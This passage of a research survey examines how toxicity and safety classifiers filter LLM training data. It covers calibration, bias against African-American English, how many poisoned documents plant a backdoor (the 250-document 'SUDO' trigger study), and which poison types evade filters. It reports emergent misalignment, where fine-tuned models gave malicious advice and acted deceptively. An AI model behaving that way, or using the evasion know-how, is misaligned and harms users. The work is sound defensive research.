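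Accuracy also varies between categories in the same language. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe* (2026), Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 0.38 to 0.78 across seven categories, and several smaller models were weak in the same three categories. *PolyGuard*, a benchmark that compared 19 guard models, found that newer models cover more kinds of risk but may do worse on the common ones. Upgrading a classifier can therefore reduce recall on the text a developer chose it to catch.

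### What a score of 0.9 means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that about 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 really are bad. All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. One standard remedy is temperature scaling. Let p be the model's probability that a text is bad. The method divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T, the temperature, and turns the result back into a probability:

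log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = (1 / T) · log[p / (1 − p)]

Hu fitted a temperature T for each model on half of the test items and checked the new probabilities on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. With T = 9, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.62. Temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it corrected no verdicts because it never moves a score across 0.5. It also preserves the order of the scores, so a harmful text that ranked below a harmless one still does.

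The correction also depends on suitable calibration data. In *Baszta*, it failed when that data lacked harmless examples. Perspective has a related problem, because Jigsaw normalised its scores on a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity on such a dataset, the odds would be 9 to 1. In a corpus where one document in 1,000 is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score would mean odds of 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9%.

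Good ranking helps if people can review the uncertain cases. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, Qwen2.5 32B's error rate fell from 13.6% on all items to 4.4% on the rest. OLMo 2 7B still misclassified 24.7% of the remaining items, because it had made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

### One million documents

Precision falls further when bad documents are rarer than the one in 100 of the earlier example. Take a corpus of one million documents, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and a filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It removes 900 poisoned documents. It also removes 2% of the 999,000 clean ones, which is 19,980. Its precision is

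900 / (900 + 19,980) ≈ 4.3%

More than 95% of what the filter removes is clean. The filter can still be worth using for pretraining, because it cuts the share of poisoned documents from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,800 while removing only 2% of the clean text. It is less useful if the clean text it removes comes mainly from particular groups of writers, or if the 100 poisoned documents left behind are enough to do damage. It is also a poor way to select documents for human review, since reviewers would have to read more than 20,000 documents to find 900 poisoned ones.

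Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error. The rates in this table are invented, and the middle row is the example above.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Poisoned documents removed | Clean documents removed | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 600 | 1,998 | 23% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Low | 97% | 8% | 970 | 79,920 | 1.2% |

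Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes 300 more poisoned documents, along with about 60 clean documents for each one. Lowering it from middle to low removes only 70 more poisoned documents, along with about 856 clean documents for each one.

Real classifiers can have steeper trade-offs between recall and false positives. When Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, its recall rose from 47% to 84%, but their counts imply that its false positive rate also rose, from about 7% to 46%. Precision fell less sharply, from 89% to 69%, because more than half of their prompts were unsafe. Their safe prompts may be harder to classify than ordinary web pages, but a filter with a false positive rate near 46% would delete a large part of a corpus.

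When poison is rare, the ranking of classifiers can also reverse. If the rates from the offensive set held for the million documents, LLaMA-2-Chat 13B would catch 858 poisoned documents at 4% precision, while Perspective would catch 521 at about 12% precision. Hu found the same pattern when weighing misses against false alarms. OLMo 2 7B missed more than half of the harmful items, but it became the best choice when at most 5% of the content was harmful and both errors counted equally.

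In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on a realistic mix by hiding 97 unsafe exchanges from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, among about 41,700 acceptable ones. Each classifier picked the 100 exchanges it rated most suspicious. OpenAI's moderation service caught 16 of the 97 unsafe exchanges, Llama Guard 3 caught 33, and WildGuard, another guard model, caught 46. When the researchers repeated the test with unsafe examples from XSTest-Response, whose explicit harms are closer to the guard models' training data, WildGuard caught 89% of them, up from 47% with ToxicChat.

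## Whose writing do the classifiers wrongly remove?

The filter in the million-document example deleted 19,980 clean documents, or 2% of the clean text. Losing a random 2% would hardly affect a language model, but toxicity classifiers make more mistakes on some people's writing than on others'. They tend to flag harmless text that mentions minority groups or is written in dialects that few of the labellers spoke.

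### How a classifier learns the bias

Abusive comments often attack people for who they are, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in abuse than in ordinary conversation. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, measured this in about 405,000 labelled comments from Civil Comments, a defunct discussion platform. Of the comments that mentioned an identity, 14.9% were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. A classifier trained on such data learns to give comments containing "gay" a higher toxicity score, even though about 85% of the comments that mention an identity are harmless. Their classifiers had false positive rates two to three times higher on comments with identity mentions.

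Jigsaw had already found this problem in its own work. Dixon and colleagues (2018) proposed testing classifiers on synthetic toxic and harmless sentences that mention different identities. Hartmann and colleagues recount that the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

Dialect bias comes mainly from the labels. African-American English has its own grammar, in which "She at the library studying" is a correct sentence, and many labellers don't know it. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that features of the dialect correlated with toxic labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive, according to the summary of the results in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). Sap and colleagues also told some labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in,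 and those labellers were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Labellers normally don't get this information. Those who labelled the 86,000 tweets used in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) saw only the text, without the author's profile or the conversation.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them. The bias usually persisted when they compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, so different vocabulary doesn't fully explain it. A classifier trained on expert labels still flagged tweets in African-American English as sexist almost twice as often as other tweets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false positive rate as high as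 46% for the dialect.

Sentiment classifiers have a similar bias. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 sentiment systems on 8,640 short sentences, built from templates so that they could change a person's apparent race or gender and nothing else. Several systems gave consistently higher scores to sentences about one race or gender, though the differences were small. In a data filter, a small difference only matters for text near the threshold. It can matter more when a developer uses sentiment scores to steer what a model writes, because this also changes which races the model writes about, as Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) warn in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*.

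### Recent classifiers

These findings are several years old, but some of the classifiers are still in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a BERT-type classifier trained on the same Jigsaw comments as Dolma's filters. It gave 10,000 tweets in African-American English an average toxicity score of 0.279, compared with 0.148 for 10,000 tweets in standard American English. The African-American English tweets also had an average "identity hate" score nearly nine times higher, although still only 0.046. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and used another model to identify the dialect, so part of the gap may reflect real differences in content. A pair of test sentences that differ by one word avoids that problem. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68 and the same sentence with "Muslim" scored 0.90, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7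 would delete only the second.

Newer guard models still mistake harmless text for abuse. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages on harmless text that looked like hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and on hateful text that contained no slurs or swearing. The table gives results for four of the systems in three languages. PolyGuard-Qwen is a multilingual moderation model, not the benchmark called PolyGuard.

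| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Romanised Hindi: harmless flagged | Romanised Hindi: hate missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
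| PolyGuard-Qwen | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The larger Qwen3Guard did better than the smaller one on both kinds of English text, so the bias varies between models. But the larger model missed even more of the hate in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The smaller model also flagged 52% of the English examples in which members of a group use a reclaimed slur about themselves.

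These examples are deliberately difficult, so the rates for ordinary web text would be lower. The guard models are also meant to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software, but the study used public test sets and compared the systems with individual native speakers who had labelled the same examples. The systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless examples as hateful.

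Reward models, which are used later in training to score a chatbot's answers so that it learns to produce better ones, show a related bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models' agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on average for African-American English than for white mainstream English. The models also frequently gave lower scores to text in African-American English. A developer who corrects the data filter may therefore meet the same bias again when training with a reward model.

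### What the filter does to the trained model

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African-American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, and that filters remove a disproportionate share of it.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) measured the effect of such a filter in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a collection of web text, after removing documents whose Perspective score was above a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, 0.1 kept 57%, and 0.05 kept 22%. Only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or higher, so even the mildest filter removed mostly text that Perspective rated as probably harmless.

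They compared the models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss is better. The strictest filter raised the overall loss to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third of the size. It raised the loss more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both about equally well (3.414 and 3.412). The unfiltered model had its lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans, yet filtering raised the loss most for this group's text. The filter therefore introduced a new bias. It also widened an existing gap for African-American English. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in the dialect, compared with 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English.

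A model's loss can change little even when what it writes changes a lot. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter on a model's output. If the filter accepts every n-token text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token by at most −(1/n) · ln ε. For example, if a filter rejects 99% of the 100-token texts about female actors, ε is 0.01 and the loss rises by at most 0.046, although the model almost stops writing about these women. Welbl and colleagues warn that similar concerns apply to filters on training data.

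Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, less toxic. One was to train it further on non-toxic comments, which resembles data filtering. The other three used a toxicity classifier or a second language model to control the output. One of these control methods multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Ordinary GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and another control method, set to high strength, raised that ratio to nearly 400. That setting is extreme, but the gap grew with strength for every method whose strength was varied. Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of half-finished tweets with those of ordinary GPT-2, and found that all the detoxified models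 were more likely to drift off topic when the tweet was in African-American English.

Both experiments used models that are small by today's standards, and a threshold of 0.05 is much stricter than most developers would choose. The experiments are still good evidence for the direction of the effect, because Welbl and colleagues changed only the training data, and the models' performance fell most on text from groups that toxicity classifiers are known to over-flag.

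Human ratings confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity but also exposed errors in the automatic scores. After strong detoxification, by filtering or other methods, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were harmless according to the raters. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The automatic scores also suggested that the models wrote more toxic text in response to African-American English. For the unfiltered model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 72% for prompts in the dialect and 59% for prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters saw almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. They rated only 100 samples for each model and dialect, so they could have missed a small difference, but Perspective probably caused much of the gap in the automatic scores.

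### Dolma's check for dialect bias

The Dolma team (Soldaini and colleagues) tested its own toxicity filter for dialect bias and concluded that there was "little to no bias". The team used the filter to score Reddit comments from forums devoted to particular countries, each with more than 50,000 comments. At every threshold, the share of comments it flagged differed by less than 5% between any two countries.

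This is reasonable evidence that the filter doesn't treat, say, Irish and Indian English very differently. It depends on most commenters living in the country concerned and speaking its variety of English, and on every forum having about the same share of toxic comments. Soldaini and colleagues state these assumptions and call location a "crude proxy" for dialect.

It is a poor proxy for African-American English, because the dialect's speakers share a country and its forums with many more people who don't speak the dialect. Suppose 5% of the comments in an American forum are in the dialect, and the filter flags 20% of them but only 10% of the rest. The forum's overall rate is then 10.5%, only half a percentage point higher than if the filter flagged all comments at the 10% rate. That difference is far too small for this check to detect.

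Location can be a better guide to dialect at a finer scale. The dialect detector that Zhou and colleagues used learned from the coordinates of 60 million tweets. The Dolma team could have run a more direct test by applying its toxicity filter to the dialect-labelled tweets in the collection it used to evaluate its language models.

### Correcting the classifier or its labels

The simplest remedy is to balance the training data, so that identity words appear in as many harmless comments as toxic ones. Reichert and colleagues did this by adding comments, some of them machine-written. In their simplest model, the false positive rate then rose from 3% to 10% for comments that mentioned an identity and from 1% to 6% for the others. The ratio between the two rates improved, so a developer who looked only at the ratio would have missed that the classifier wrongly flagged more comments in both groups.

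Zhou and colleagues compared several remedies for dialect bias. One trains the classifier alongside a second model whose only input is the probable dialect, then discards the second model, so that the classifier relies more on other features. Another trains only on the third of the examples that are hardest for a classifier, since the easy ones may teach shortcuts.

The researchers also tried correcting the labels. They used GPT-3 to translate tweets from African-American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in the dialect. They checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them.

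| Training method | False positive rate, African-American English | Tweets flagged, African-American authors | Tweets flagged, white authors | Ratio between authors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Helper model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Correcting the labels worked best on both measures, with an F1 only 0.7 points lower. Training on the hardest third of the data reduced false positives on the dialect but increased the ratio between African-American and white authors. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since training on a random third brought the ratio down to 1.60. The test set's labels had the same kind of bias, so the false positive rates are approximate.

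The result still makes sense, because debiasing methods try to stop a classifier from learning a pattern that remains in its labels, while relabelling removes some of the pattern. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 translations in practice, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little text in the dialect and can add toxic language. They recommend recruiting labellers who speak the dialect. That costs more, but a developer who reuses a pretrained classifier can at least ask who labelled its data.

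### Where poison passes most easily

When a classifier over-flags a dialect, the filter is also more likely to remove poison written in that dialect. Attackers benefit where the classifier misses abuse. They can choose the language and wording of the poison, so the filter's lowest recall across languages and wordings matters more for security than its average.

At the rates in the guard-model table, the larger Qwen3Guard would miss about 86 of 1,000 poisoned documents containing the kind of hate tested if they were in English, and about 771 if they were in romanised Hindi. Perspective has similar gaps. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

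A classifier that over-flags a group's ordinary writing can also miss abuse aimed at that group. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language agreed better with labellers who held more racist beliefs. It also reports that those labellers were less likely to call such language toxic and more likely to call African-American English toxic. A filter that reproduced their judgements would delete harmless tweets by Black authors and keep some of the abuse aimed at them.

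Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of the harmless examples in romanised Hindi, up from 23%, when Sabadin and colleagues also counted its "controversial" verdicts as flags. In the other ten languages, it flagged between 78% and 85%. The classifier needs better training examples in the languages where it is weak to catch more poison without deleting so much ordinary writing. A developer also has to measure recall separately for each language, because average recall on a mostly English corpus can be high even if the filter misses nearly all the abuse in Hindi.

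## How much harm does the poison that slips through do?

When Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA-2 chatbot on filtered data, their best filter removed roughly 85% of the offensive conversations but prevented only a little over half of the toxicity those conversations would have caused.

### Three chatbots trained on filtered data

The researchers fine-tuned three models on small talk from PersonaChat mixed with toxic exchanges: BART, a language model with 140 million parameters; BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta with 400 million; and LLaMA-2-Chat, with 7 billion. The offensive training set had 40,000 exchanges, 12,000 of them toxic (an injection rate of 30%). The specialised training set had 22,000 exchanges, 2,200 of them toxic (10%). They trained every chatbot three times, with a new random sample of small talk each time, and averaged the results.

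They then gave each chatbot 1,000 toxic prompts and counted the toxic replies with a separate classifier, which also makes mistakes. The table gives the response toxicity rates.

| Training data | BlenderBot, offensive | BART, offensive | LLaMA-2, offensive | BlenderBot, specialised | BART, specialised | LLaMA-2, specialised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No poison | 4.6% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 13.1% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
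| Poison, no filter | 14.2% | 22.8% | 50.8% | 69.9% | 79.8% | 59.6% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat as filter | 6.5% | 12.6% | 28.2% | 42.6% | 52.1% | 44.1% |
| OpenAI's service as filter | 9.6% | 15.1% | 38.0% | 60.2% | 75.3% | 53.0% |
| Perspective as filter | 8.3% | 12.5% | 29.0% | 52.5% | 67.7% | 51.7% |

Every filter helped, but none returned any chatbot to its rate without poison. The rate on harmless prompts was close to zero even without a filter. A chatbot trained on this poison would therefore seem fine to most users but fail those whose conversations had already turned abusive or distressing.

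If the earlier recall figures hold here, LLaMA-2-Chat missed roughly 1,700 of the 12,000 offensive exchanges, OpenAI's service 5,400 and Perspective 5,700. Perspective therefore left more than three times as much poison as LLaMA-2-Chat, yet the LLaMA-2 chatbot was almost as toxic after the LLaMA-2-Chat filter (28.2%) as after Perspective (29.0%). The exchanges that Perspective misses may be milder and have less effect. Or 1,700 examples may have been enough to produce most of the effect this material could have, so that another 4,000 added little. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but recall alone would have been a poor predictor of the chatbots' toxicity.

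The specialised results are more worrying. By the same estimate, filtering with LLaMA-2-Chat left about 370 toxic exchanges, under 2% of the filtered data. Even so, 44.1% of the LLaMA-2 chatbot's replies to toxic prompts were still toxic.

### The 250-document study

An injection rate of 10% or 30% is plausible for a small dataset from a stranger, but not for a crawl of the web. Researchers also used to measure attacks on pretraining data by the share of data poisoned. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three of their four attacks to survive later training, and that 0.001% was enough for the simplest one. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens of poison, which would be hard to place unnoticed. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, larger models are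 safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to place more poison.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and trained each combination three times.

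The backdoor was deliberately simple. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger. To test for this, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. If the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was noticeably damaged.

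At every model size, the increase exceeded 200 with 250 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. A 0.1% share would have required about 600 times as much poison. Halving or doubling the clean data for a model of fixed size also made little difference. A likely reason is that the trigger is so rare that even a large number of clean documents teaches the model nothing different about it.

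The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and the behaviour is fairly harmless. The pretraining experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters, which the researchers did not post-train. When they continued training a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

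### Count or share?

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly supported the idea that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor takes hold, but 250 has not held up as a general threshold. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across 161 fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall*, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than about 750 examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a much smaller test in which the success rate rose from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25.

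Harder behaviours can need far more poisoned documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of a 4-billion-parameter model, then gave it a full course of further training on clean data and tested whether a rare trigger could make it run an attacker's command. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any of 32 attempts worked. It succeeded on about 10% of prompts with 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. The last two figures each come from a single run, so the difference between them is probably noise. A different kind of trigger worked far more often with the same amount of poison, so the number of documents needed depends on the trigger as well as the behaviour.

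There is also evidence that the poison's effect depends on its share of the training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poison that shifts a model's opinions during fine-tuning. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, a 40% share in both cases.

That might suggest that backdoors follow the count and opinions follow the share, but the results of another experiment don't fit such a neat division. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, added text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroen over Renault, to the pretraining data of five models. They measured how much more often each poisoned model preferred the favoured company than a clean model did. They set the poison as a share of tokens, but multiplying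 that share by the size of each training set gives the count:

| Model size (parameters) | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Shift in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar counts produced similar shifts even though the shares differed tenfold. At the same share of 0.01%, the larger model shifted almost twice as far as the smaller one. The models differ in size as well as data, so this is only suggestive evidence that the count can matter for opinions too.

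A filter with 90% recall cuts the poison about tenfold. In the same experiment, a tenfold cut from 0.1% to 0.01% roughly halved the shift for the 65-million-parameter model, from 18.6 to 9.5 points. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the same cut reduced the shift only from 19.0 to 18.7 points, and a hundredfold cut still left 11.2. Clean instruction tuning reduced that model's shift much more, to about 3 points at all three levels of poison.

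### How much recall a filter needs

Suppose N poisoned documents enter a dataset and k of them are enough to plant a backdoor. A filter with recall r leaves N(1 − r) of them. To keep the number of survivors below k, the filter needs

N(1 − r) < k, or r > 1 − k/N

With k = 250, the required recall is 75% if 1,000 poisoned documents enter and 97.5% if 10,000 do. The table also includes two other values of k, from the fine-tuning experiments with thresholds near 25 and 750.

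| Poisoned documents (N) | k = 25 | k = 250 | k = 750 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 75% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 99.75% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9975% | 99.975% | 99.925% |

No classifier in the earlier comparisons comes near the figures in the bottom row. OpenAI's service had 55% recall on offensive conversations. At that rate, fewer than 250 poisoned documents get through only if fewer than about 560 enter. At LLaMA-2-Chat's 86% recall, the limit is about 1,800. Both limits are generous because they assume that the classifiers recognise backdoor documents as well as they recognise insults. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters "need to have near-perfect recall".

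The formula's main assumption is that k carries over from one behaviour to another, but the experiments above put k anywhere from a couple of dozen to many thousands. Even for the gibberish backdoor, the threshold is only known to lie between 100 documents, which failed, and 250, which worked. A cautious developer would use k = 100, which raises the required recall to 90% for 1,000 poisoned documents and 99% for 10,000. The filter in the million-document example had 90% recall, so it left exactly 100 of the 1,000 poisoned documents. That was too few to plant the gibberish backdoor, but four times the number that worked in the smallest fine-tuning test.

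The formula also assumes that the filter misses each poisoned document independently and with the same probability. In practice, an attacker is likely to write hundreds of documents from one template, and a classifier that misses one of them will probably miss most of the others. Its recall on that batch could then be close to zero, even if its average recall is high. A filter with mediocre average recall may also catch every document in a clumsily written batch.

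Finally, the developer doesn't know N, the number of poisoned documents in the crawl before filtering, and can't work it out from the filter's recall on a test set. The developer can therefore calculate how many poisoned documents the filter could withstand, but can't tell whether the crawl contained more than that.

### When partial filtering still helps

A filter that misses the required recall isn't necessarily useless. Some kinds of harm have no threshold, so each bad document removed reduces the damage a little. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text. They compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design and found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

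Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and the length of training. When poison is rare, a filter with recall r reduces the poisoned share from ε to about (1 − r)ε, so it multiplies the damage by (1 − r)^a. A filter with 90% recall would remove 90% of the damage if a were 1, and about 68% if a were 0.5. Either reduction is worth having, so a filter can be useful without near-perfect recall. The same reasoning applies to abusive text that enters a dataset by accident, as long as the harm grows gradually, because nobody adds more of it to make up for what the filter removes.

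Even a filter that misses some poison forces a deliberate attacker to place more of it. To get k documents past a filter with recall r, the attacker has to place k/(1 − r), so 90% recall makes the attack ten times as large and 99% makes it a hundred times as large. How much that matters depends on how hard each document is to place. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a training set. Only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, about 72% of test comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived ordinary quality filters. The combined chance is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. A further filter with 90% recall would raise that to 1.9 million. An attacker could perhaps automate the posting, but sites would have many more chances to notice.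 A contractor who supplies a few thousand training conversations has even less room to add more poison.

Little deliberate poison seems to have slipped through yet, at least from the few sources researchers have traced. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed the output of tools that opponents of AI use to feed junk or subtly wrong text to crawlers. They found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl but only one page in FineWeb, a widely used training set built from Common Crawl. The 564 documents aren't comparable to the figure of 250, because they don't all teach a model the same response to the same trigger.

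Forcing attackers to publish more poison helps least against those who can publish almost without limit. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes a network of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda, some of which DFRLab found in Common Crawl. A filter that caught 90% of a million such articles would leave 100,000, and the network could replace the articles it lost by publishing more.

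## Why can poisoned data pass a classifier that works as intended?

Even a toxicity classifier with perfect recall would pass a polite article that gives the wrong dose of a drug, because the article isn't toxic. Many backdoor documents also contain nothing toxic to detect. The estimate that OpenAI's moderation service could cope with up to about 560 poisoned documents assumed that it detects them as well as it detects insults, which isn't true of these documents.

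### What each classifier would see

A model learns the "seven teapots" backdoor because the same phrase and reply appear together a few hundred times in its training data. The filter scores each example separately, so the repetition doesn't affect any score. If the phrase triggered insults instead, the poisoned examples would normally contain insults, and a toxicity classifier would have a fair chance of catching them. Backdoors therefore pass most easily when they trigger behaviour that looks innocent in writing, such as recommending one bank to anyone who mentions a mortgage.

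A sentiment classifier would score promotional poison, such as the text Graf and colleagues used to favour one car maker, as positive, but it would score many honest reviews as positive too. Suppose a brand of tea has 400 honest reviews with an average sentiment score of 0.55, and someone adds 600 fake ones with an average of 0.70. The overall average rises to 0.64, even if no fake review scores higher than a satisfied customer's. A threshold that removed the fake reviews would also remove those from satisfied customers, leaving mainly complaints about the tea in the training data.

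Another difficulty is that a reader has to know some medicine or programming to notice false facts or flawed code. The table gives likely verdicts, which are predictions based on what each type of classifier scores, not test results.

| Poison | Toxicity classifier | Safety classifier | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd phrase paired with a harmless-looking reply | Polite | No listed hazard | Neutral |
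| Many articles that mildly favour one company | Polite | No listed hazard | Mildly positive, like a normal review |
| False medical claim in the style of a journal article | Polite | Safe, unless the classifier knows that the claim is false and dangerous | Neutral or hopeful |
| Working code with a security flaw | Polite | Ordinary programming help, unless the classifier recognises the flaw | Neutral |
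| Number sequences from a biased model | Only numbers | Only numbers | Only numbers |

The safety column is the least certain, because a large language model used as a safety classifier may well recognise a crude medical error, provided its written policy includes checking for errors.

### Flawed code and bad advice

Suppose a user asks for a function that looks up customers by name, and the assistant writes code that inserts whatever is typed directly into a database command. The code works, but someone who types a command instead of a name may be able to read or delete the whole database. A model trained on many such answers will probably write insecure code. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that it may also give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code.

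Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. A security scanner that checks only the code would flag both insecure datasets, although only one of them had the broader effect.

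Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each type of answer and asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When one model trained on bad car-maintenance advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

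Models became misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on the correct ones. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on the cartoonish answers more often gave absurd replies, which counted as incoherent. Still, bad advice caused at least as much misalignment when it was harder to spot. Wang and colleagues warn that wrong but innocuous-looking data could get past safeguards designed to detect malicious data.

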